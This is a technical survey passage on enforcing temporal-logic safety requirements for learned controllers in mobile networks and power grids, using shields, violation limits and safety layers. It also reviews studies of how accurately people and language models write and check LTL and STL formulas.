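A limit of one violation per 100 seconds allows 864 a day. In return, the cell shares for an extra 1,728 seconds, so the operators accept one outage for every two seconds of extra sharing. This ratio is the break-even fine again, which the operators have set implicitly by choosing the limit.

Under the dip formula, this policy is no better than always sharing, because both are certain to violate it eventually. The formula now only defines what counts as a violation, and the limit sets how many are acceptable. Voloshin and colleagues argue that such limits are hard to set and interpret, and inappropriate for safety-critical problems. Shah and colleagues likewise distinguish their absolute constraints from limits on expected violations.

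The objection is strongest when a single violation does irreversible harm. No operator would let a robot collide with a person once every 100 steps in exchange for 2% more reward. For dropped video calls, such a trade may be reasonable, and the operators would do better to discuss it openly than to leave it implicit in a limit.

But an absolute constraint can't always be met. When holding fails one time in ten, even an agent that always holds breaks the rule about every three hours. A limit close to that rate still requires nearly the safest behaviour possible. A limit of one violation per 100 seconds is about 110 times looser, and most of the violations it allows are avoidable.

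The looser limit is much easier to check. At that limit, an hour of operation should contain about 36 violations, enough to notice if the true rate is twice as high. Checking a limit of one every three hours with the same confidence would take four and a half days of readings, and checking a limit of one a year would take 36 years.

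## Trials on radio networks and power grids, from 2021

A shield needs a model of the environment. A small table is enough for the radio cell, but the operator of a real network doesn't have one. In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) built a model from an agent's own training data and used it to shield the agent. A RAN, or radio access network, is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations.

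### Antenna tilt at Ericsson

Operators can tilt a base station's antennas remotely. Tilting them further down strengthens the signal in a smaller area, adds capacity there and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but too much tilt leaves some users without coverage. Nikou and colleagues simulated an urban network with seven base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 randomly placed users. Each antenna could tilt between 1 and 16 degrees. At every step, the agent chose independently for each cell whether to move the antenna up or down by a fixed amount or leave it alone. Its inputs were the tilt and between 15 and 45 measurements, such as coverage, congestion and "quality", which reflects interference between cells.

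The researchers first trained an ordinary agent in the simulator and recorded the state, action, reward and next state at every step. A model with all the measurements would be too large, since ten levels for each of 15 measurements give 10¹⁵ states. They therefore kept only the measurements that the formula mentions and divided their values into bins. Three measurements with ten levels each need only 1,000 states.

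A program then labelled each state with propositions such as "coverage high", combined the model with an automaton for the formula, and searched for traces that violated that formula. The shield blocked any action with a 10% probability of leading to such a trace. When a formula left no safe trace, the researchers changed it by trial and error.

They report results for two formulas, neither of which quite matches its English description. One requires good signal-to-interference ratio, coverage and quality at every step. The other concerns coverage, quality and overshooting, which means that an antenna's signal reaches too far into other cells.

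| Formula | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal ratio, coverage and quality | Safe states | 76% | 81.6% |
| Signal ratio, coverage and quality | Total reward | 24,704 | 41,622.5 |
| Coverage, quality and overshooting | Unsafe states | 994 | 639 |

Unsafe states became about a quarter less common under one formula and a third less common under the other. Nikou and colleagues don't report the number of runs or the spread of results, so it is unknown how much of the change is due to chance. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou, Orlić and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account of the same system, reports a 68% gain in reward alongside the fall from 994 to 639 but doesn't name the formula, so it is unclear which numbers belong together.

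The shielded agent probably earned more reward because it learned faster, since a shield only removes options and can't raise the best achievable reward. Coverage and quality count in both the reward and the formulas, so blocking actions that harm them also steers the agent towards higher reward. Both totals are positive, but the published reward for a step, −log(1 + coverage² + capacity² + quality²), is never positive. The experiments must have used a different scale or formula.

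### Why the shield let violations through

A shield with an exact model and no tolerated risk would have prevented every avoidable violation. Nikou and colleagues' shield used an inexact model and tolerated some risk, and they didn't measure how much each contributed to the violations.

The 10% threshold deliberately allows some risk. An action with a 9% chance of leading to a violation passes every time the agent proposes it. If the agent took ten such actions in a row, with independent risks, the chance of at least one violation would be 61%. Nikou and colleagues note that the threshold could be lower, and at the extreme could block any action with a non-zero risk. That setting would block every action in a network where all actions carry some risk.

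The model is also only an estimate. It can't contain a transition that never occurred in training, and the shield doesn't allow for error, whereas later work does so with probability intervals. Leaving out measurements that the formula doesn't mention adds to the error. Suppose tilting an antenna down carries a 1% risk when the cell is quiet and a 17% risk when it is congested, but the formula leaves out congestion. If both situations are equally common, the model gives a risk of 9%, and the shield allows the action in both. Nikou and colleagues say they have yet to assess how much this simplification reduces accuracy.

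Neighbouring cells may also have contributed to the violations. The agent treats each cell separately, although one antenna's tilt changes the interference in the next cell. If the shield also works cell by cell, it can't stop a violation that a neighbouring cell causes. Other violations may have been unavoidable, since a simulation that begins with poor coverage stays unsafe until the antennas have moved.

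Another Ericsson team had already tried a shield that used no formula, on a simulated network of the same size. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) call an action safe if it performs at least as well as a trusted baseline, such as the rules that operators already use. One version of their shield predicts the coverage, capacity and quality that each proposed action would produce and picks the best action. Another almost always follows the baseline at first and gives the agent more control as its rewards improve.

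In tests with six random seeds, the unrestricted agent began with a much higher coverage risk than the baseline. The agent with the predicting shield stayed close to the baseline and slightly outperformed it early on. A predictor trained on records from a real network worked about as well as one trained on simulated data. However, this shield uses only the next state to evaluate each action, so it cannot enforce a rule about several steps.

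### Ten minutes of overload on a power line

The closest test of the dip formula involves a power grid. Cheng and colleagues studied a learned controller that reads production, consumption and the load on each power line every five minutes. It can change how the lines connect, which costs less than paying power stations to alter their output. The ten-minute limit on overloads comes from a 2020 competition for such controllers, and the sampled formula tightens it to "no two overloaded readings in a row".

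The lower bound of 0.8912 on the probability of meeting the real requirement comes from statistical model checking, which simulates a system repeatedly and estimates how often it satisfies a formula. The target error rate was 0.001.

The true probability could be much higher, because some of the roughly 11% of runs that failed the sampled formula may have kept their overloads within ten minutes. A seven-minute overload, for example, fails the formula in two cases out of five. Cheng and colleagues tested only one sampling interval, so the difference between the sampled and true probabilities is unknown.

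They also don't state how long a run lasted, or whether the 0.8912 figure covers one line or all of them. If it were the probability of no violation in one day, and the days were independent, the chance of a month without a violation would be about 3%.

Cheng and colleagues don't compare the controller with an unprotected one or with a simple rule. They didn't use the formula to train the controller or choose its actions, so the result describes how well an existing controller behaves and can't show that the formula made it safer. They list shields for the grid as future work.

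### Network slices and average limits

Researchers who train agents for mobile networks usually set limits on averages or counts. Many work on slicing, which divides a base station's capacity among virtual networks, or slices, for services such as video, voice and games. The trade-off resembles the one in the cell, since capacity given to one slice is unavailable to the others.

*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) limits the delay, not the throughput, of a virtual-reality gaming slice. Every 100 milliseconds, its agent divides the bandwidth among gaming, video and voice. *SafeSlice* sets a cumulative limit on the average delay over a long period and an instantaneous limit on the average delay in each 100-millisecond window. The reward handles the cumulative limit by weighting bandwidth savings and short delays equally.

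A safety layer handles the instantaneous limit, using a separate model trained on simulated data to predict the delay that each allocation would cause. If the predicted delay for the agent's choice exceeds the limit, the layer replaces that choice with the most similar allocation that the model predicts to be safe. The layer acts as a shield placed after the agent, but it uses a learned prediction instead of an automaton.

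The simulated tests of *SafeSlice* used recorded traffic from two games, sometimes with unfamiliar traffic levels or with the delay limit cut from 10 to 5 milliseconds. Compared with the baselines, *SafeSlice* reduced average delay by up to 83.23%, instantaneous violations by up to 93.24% and bandwidth use by up to 22.13%. The bandwidth reduction is relative to a baseline that adjusts a penalty multiplier during training and performed well only in conditions like those it had trained on. *SafeSlice* used more bandwidth than the other baseline, the same kind of agent without a safety layer.

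The violations that remained were more frequent under the 5-millisecond limit. Nagib and colleagues suggest that prediction error was a cause, since it was typically 4.42 milliseconds, nearly as large as the limit. But they also report, without figures, that a perfect predictor performed about the same. An overloaded base station may sometimes have no allocation that meets the limit, in which case no safety layer could prevent a violation.

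Neither the instantaneous limit nor the cumulative one controls how long a bad spell lasts. The instantaneous limit is like G ¬low, which would stop the agent in the cell from ever sharing. The cumulative limit doesn't depend on the order of events, so four bad windows in a row count the same as four spread over an hour.

*CLARA* (2021) constrains throughput. Its agent divides 100 Mbit/s among three types of users, and the constraint limits the discounted sum of the share of demand that goes unmet at each step. Apart from discounting, a complete outage for one step counts as much as a 25% shortfall in each of four steps. *RSLAQ* (2025) measures the share of a slice's users whose service agreement is violated, and *SliceWise* (2026) constrains the expected long-term share of users whose delay is within the limit.

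### SlicePlanner, over the air

*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) sets a minimum throughput and a maximum delay for each slice, and both limits apply to averages over a recent window. The controller acts when a slice misses either limit. A trained model predicts the effect of each possible new setting and adds a margin for uncertainty. The controller discards settings that might break a limit or that contradict rules learned from past records, and a language model picks from a ranked list of the rest. After the change, the controller measures the result and restores the old setting unless performance improved without harming another slice.

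In simulation, 26 users shared three slices, and demand rose to 2.5 times its normal level for 50 of the 500 steps. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Controller | Delay violations, broadband slice | Delay violations, low-delay slice | Throughput (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocation | 38.2% | 41.5% | 47.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% | 13.4% | 52.7 |
| *SlicePlanner* without checks after each change | 8.9% | 11.2% | 53.1 |
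| *SlicePlanner* without learned rules | 9.3% | 12.0% | 52.8 |
| *SlicePlanner* | 5.2% | 6.8% | 53.6 |

The paper's headline results come from the broadband column, which shows 86% fewer violations than a fixed allocation and 50% fewer than reinforcement learning. The abstract presents these reductions as results of the over-the-air test, but that test included neither the fixed allocation nor the reinforcement learning controller.

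The over-the-air test used one base station and two commercial 5G devices. Every second, the controller checked the previous ten seconds and acted if a device's packet loss exceeded 1.5%. It then waited ten seconds before evaluating the change. *SlicePlanner* had lower peaks in packet loss and delay variation, and met its throughput targets more often, than a lookup of similar past situations, a predictor without safety checks, or a language model acting alone.

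In the simulation, throughput had to average 2 Mbit/s over five steps, so four steps at 0 followed by one at 10 Mbit/s would pass. The over-the-air controller is also too slow to enforce the dip requirement, because a four-second dip could begin and end during the ten seconds it waits before judging a change.

### Limits on the length of a gap

Some radio engineers do limit how long an interruption lasts, but they measure message deliveries instead of throughput. Mobile standards define a "survival time", which is how long an application can continue without receiving an expected message. *An MDP approach for radio resource allocation* (Corlay and Sibel, 2023) uses it for driving trains remotely in railway yards, where the driver depends on live video.

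In Corlay and Sibel's model, several users compete for a single radio slot at a time. Each user's state includes a countdown to failure, which restarts after a complete delivery or a failure. The countdown serves the same purpose as the count in the dip automaton, but Corlay and Sibel added it by hand, without a temporal formula. Each failure carries a penalty of 1, which pushes the scheduler to make failures rare but can't rule them out.

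The simulations had three users, whose transmissions failed with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. In the hardest setting, the optimal scheduler needed a survival time of 10 slots to keep failures to one in 10,000 slots, or one every ten seconds at one slot per millisecond. A rule that always served the user closest to failure needed 12 slots. A rule that also considered each user's error rate, adapted from *An application-oriented scheduler* (Sibel, Gresset and Corlay, 2023), needed 11.

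Two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning fell short of the optimum. One used the true error rates in training, so it encountered few failed transmissions for the two users with good connections. The other used exaggerated error rates in training and outperformed both simple rules once the survival time reached 11 slots.

Cheng and colleagues tested the duration-limited formula on power lines, but no published trial appears to enforce a limit on how long a throughput dip can last.

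The formula already appears in radio research. Chen, Giustini and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning*, give an example in which throughput must exceed 50 Mbit/s at least once in any six consecutive time steps, which is the dip requirement with a limit of five. They learn such formulas from network recordings to predict whether users were satisfied, and don't use them for control.

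Metere, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification*, also analyse a network without controlling it. They used a probabilistic model checker to study when cells should switch to standby, in a model with three cells and nine users. They argue that this analysis should come before developing the controller.

A trial on throughput would need a more realistic model than the cell's coin tosses, because radio losses come in bursts. Engineers often describe a connection by its loss rate and average burst length. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Survival-Time Risk Beyond Low-Order Channel Models*, showed that these two numbers don't determine the risk of a long gap. In their example, a fifth of transmissions fail and a burst lasts 2.5 slots on average. The standard model fitted to these numbers gives a 1.5% chance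 of 12 losses in a row within 60 slots, but another connection with the same two numbers has about a 24% chance.

They found the same problem in recordings from 171 links between low-power sensor radios. For each link, they chose the shortest survival time at which the fitted model gave a failure risk of at most 1%. The measured risk was above 1% on 55% of the links, and on some it was many times the model's prediction. If a shield for the dip requirement relied on such a model, it could allow sharing when a fourth low reading is much more likely than predicted.

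## Whether people write and read the formulas correctly, from 2022

Shields, rewards and limits all enforce whatever formula the designer supplies, even if it is wrong. In the antenna-tilt study, Nikou and colleagues printed three formulas with English descriptions, and none matches its description. In the table, "weak" stands for a low signal-to-interference ratio, "cov" and "qual" for high coverage and high quality, and "over" for overshooting.

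| English description | Published formula | Formula that matches the English |
|---|---|---|
| Signal ratio, coverage and quality "are never degraded together" | G(¬weak ∧ qual ∧ cov) | G ¬(weak ∧ ¬qual ∧ ¬cov) |
| The antenna "never overshoots" and eventually achieves high coverage and quality | F cov ∧ F qual ∧ F ¬over | G ¬over ∧ F cov ∧ F qual |
| High coverage and high quality "over all futures" | G(F cov) ∧ F qual | G(F cov ∧ F qual) |

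The formula in the first row is much too strict. Of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no facts, the English allows all but the one in which everything is bad, while the formula allows only the one in which everything is good.

The overshooting formula is too loose, since an antenna that overshoots at every step but one satisfies it. It also has no bad prefixes, because each of its three parts can still come true later. The formula alone doesn't make any single state unsafe, so the published counts of 994 and 639 unsafe states must come from some other rule.

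In the last row, a misplaced bracket leaves quality outside the G, so quality only has to be high once. The English is also vague, since "over all futures" could mean "at every step", which would be written G(cov ∧ qual). Readers can't tell which version the software enforced.

### Missing "always" and other common mistakes

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a robotics talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience spotted it. Two of the researchers were there and wondered how common such mistakes were.

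One study collected questions from 90 students on a logic course, then gave the best questions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions described simple things, such as a panel with three coloured lights. When translating English into LTL, both groups of students got 47% of answers wrong and the researchers 28%. When explaining a formula in English, the students got 23% to 24% wrong and the researchers 15%.

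The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. In the cell, the dip formula without its G is low → X ¬low ∨ XX ¬low ∨ XXX ¬low, which constrains only the first four readings. If the reading at step 0 is not low, the formula is true whatever happens later.

Some people, including researchers, also misused F. When asked to write "the red light is on in exactly one state", they answered F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which allows the light to go on and off many times before it stays off. They seem to have read F as referring to the first red state. A correct answer is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

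People reading formulas had the most trouble with "until." Nine of the 11 students who spoke aloud thought that "red U green" could hold without green ever coming on. Others thought that red had to go off when green came on. Greenman and colleagues themselves mistakenly call (G red) U ¬red unsatisfiable. Under their own definition, it holds whenever red is off at step 0, because the left side then doesn't have to hold at any step.

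*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included a question very close to the dip requirement: "Red cannot stay on for 3 states in a row." Eleven answers from beginners were G ¬XXX red. These beginners took XXX red to mean "red for the next three states", but it refers only to the state three steps ahead, so the formula forbids red from step 3 onwards. The same mistake with the dip requirement gives G ¬XXXX low, which forbids every low reading from step 4 onwards but allows four in a row at steps 0 to 3.

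The table shows the share of wrong answers in that study:

| Group | Judging whether a trace satisfies a formula | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students taught both infinite-trace and finite-trace LTL | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium on finite-trace logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
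| 24 beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the columns are easier to compare than the rows. The symposium respondents were also short of time. In every group, though, people judged traces most accurately and wrote formulas least accurately.

Some mistakes were specific to finite traces. In seven answers, respondents missed that no finite trace containing red can satisfy G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), because each red state requires another red state two steps later. A designer who trains an agent in episodes could easily make the same mistake.

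### Approving a formula that allows failure

Researchers often present logical formulas as easy for people to check. Raha et al. (2022), who learn formulas from traces, call them "typically easy to interpret by human users". *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors.

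One study tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL formula that constrained the blue team's moves. For each situation, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game, no plan could satisfy the formula, or some plans satisfied it and still lost.

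Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no measurable difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

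This is harder than reading a formula, because the participant has to imagine every plan the formula allows. The game was also new to everyone, and little was at stake. But an engineer who signs off a safety rule has to do the same kind of thinking, and approving a rule that permits failure, such as the overshooting formula, is the more dangerous mistake.

### Translation by language models

If people are poor at writing formulas, a language model could write them instead. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues tested this in *Automating Requirements Formalization* (2026) on 218 real requirements for systems such as a medical ventilator, an autopilot and robots in the nuclear industry. Experts had written reference formulas, and a single requirement could have as many as 64 plausible ones because the English was often ambiguous. A method succeeded if at least one of its ten attempts was equivalent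 to any plausible formula, which is a generous standard.

The program ARTEMIS has a language model rewrite the requirement in a restricted form of English, which ordinary software then converts to LTL. Overall, it succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best competing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. Requirements with longer formulas were much harder. On those in the robot set, GPT-4.1 succeeded 38% of the time through ARTEMIS and never through the other methods. Even when Gemini produced up to 1,000 candidates per requirement, 31 of the 218 requirements (14%) had no plausible formula.

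Both models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so these figures probably overstate today's error rates. But a better model can't remove the ambiguity, because only the operators know which meaning they intend. "Exceeding sensor limits" can refer to the moment the limits are first exceeded or to every moment they remain exceeded. In the cell, "throughput must recover within three readings" may or may not count the first low reading as one of the three.

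*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the models also had to explain each formula in English, to help the people checking it. The explanations help show what a formula was meant to do, but they're weaker as a check, because a model can restate the requirement correctly next to a formula that doesn't express it.

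Example traces avoid this problem. Given two candidate formulas, a model checker can look for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, and a person then decides whether that behaviour is acceptable. For example, the trace "low low low good" distinguishes the two interpretations of "within three readings". ARTEMIS picks traces that eliminate about half of the candidates whichever way the person answers. It needed at most 11 traces for any requirement, while an older tool, LTLTalk, needed up to 93. However, this test replaced the person with a program that always answered according to an expert's formula, and the researchers made sure that at least one candidate was right.

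Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, designed their tool, PICK, to allow for users' mistakes and for cases where all of a model's candidates are wrong. PICK shows two examples at a time, drops a candidate only after two votes against it, and can end with none left. They first tested it on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, with 50 people in each group. In a task where every candidate was wrong, 26% of the people who only read the candidates noticed, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. The gains were similar or larger in one other task and smaller in the remaining two. For LTL, they report that novices using PICK matched people trained in the logic.

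In *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), participants who knew almost no LTL judged traces to choose among candidate formulas, which were answers people had given in the earlier studies of misconceptions. They judged a median of 8 traces for 3 candidates, 10 for 7 and 13 for 9. If each judgment halved the remaining candidates, about four judgments would settle nine candidates, so much of the extra work is protection against careless clicks.

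### Learning the requirement from labelled runs

People can sometimes recognise a bad run even when nobody can write the requirement down. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start with an STL formula whose numerical thresholds are blank and a few runs labelled safe or unsafe. A program fills in the thresholds that best fit the labels, and the agent learns a policy under the resulting constraint. A human expert then labels new runs of that policy, the program adjusts the thresholds, and the cycle repeats. In their simulations, the policies performed almost as well as ones trained with the true constraint.

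Their method learns limits on values but not on time. In the cell, it could find the 50 Mbit/s threshold in G(x ≥ 50) but not the three-reading limit in the dip requirement. Labelled traces can also be used to find that limit. Suppose the operators accept a trace whose longest dip lasts two readings and reject one with a dip of six. Limits of two, three, four and five readings all fit. Asking the operators about a dip of four narrows these to two, and one more question narrows them to one.

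Labels from the agent's own runs may not reveal that a limit is too strict. If the program starts with a limit of two and the agent obeys it, no run contains a dip of three for the operators to judge. The program has to try looser limits, or the operators have to judge traces that the agent didn't produce. The labels also need to cover unsafe examples, because a formula that allows everything fits perfectly if every labelled run is acceptable.

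Other researchers learn the whole formula from examples, which brings back the problem of reading it. Siu and colleagues quote a learned formula that combines three conditions, one of which requires a variable z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Such a formula may separate good runs from bad ones, but an engineer would find it hard to tell whether it is the right rule.

### Test traces for the dip requirement

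The operators already have two test traces that catch a wrong limit: "low low low good" must pass and "low low low low" must fail. A designer can check whether these traces are enough by putting known mistakes into the correct formula and seeing which ones the traces catch. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues use a similar method, which they call semantic mutation, to create wrong answers for an online LTL tutor.

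The table applies four mistakes to the dip formula. Every trace continues with good readings forever.

| Trace | Correct verdict | G left out | Limit of two instead of three | G ¬XXXX low | F ¬low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low low low good | pass | pass | fails wrongly | pass | pass |
| low low low low | fail | fail | fail | passes wrongly | passes wrongly |
| good low low low low | fail | passes wrongly | fail | fail | passes wrongly |
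| good good low low low | pass | pass | fails wrongly | fails wrongly | pass |

The first two traces reveal three of the four mistakes but not the missing G, which was the most common mistake in the 2022 study. Both traces start with a dip, and step 0 is the only step where the formula without G applies. The third trace reveals the mistake because its forbidden dip comes one step later. For training in episodes, the designer should add a trace that ends on a low reading, since the two forms of the dip formula give different results for it.

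Software can also check whether any trace satisfies a formula. This would catch G(low ∧ X ¬low), a mistaken way to write "every low reading is followed by a good one". No trace satisfies it, because every reading after the first would have to be both low and good. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic with Bounded Temporal Operators* (2025) addresses the same question for sets of STL requirements, which can contradict one another even if each is reasonable alone.

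People tend to approve what they are shown, so the operators should judge each trace before they see whether the formula allows it. They should also see some long traces, such as three low readings followed by one good reading, repeated forever, which the correct formula allows. If they reject that trace, the requirement itself is incomplete.
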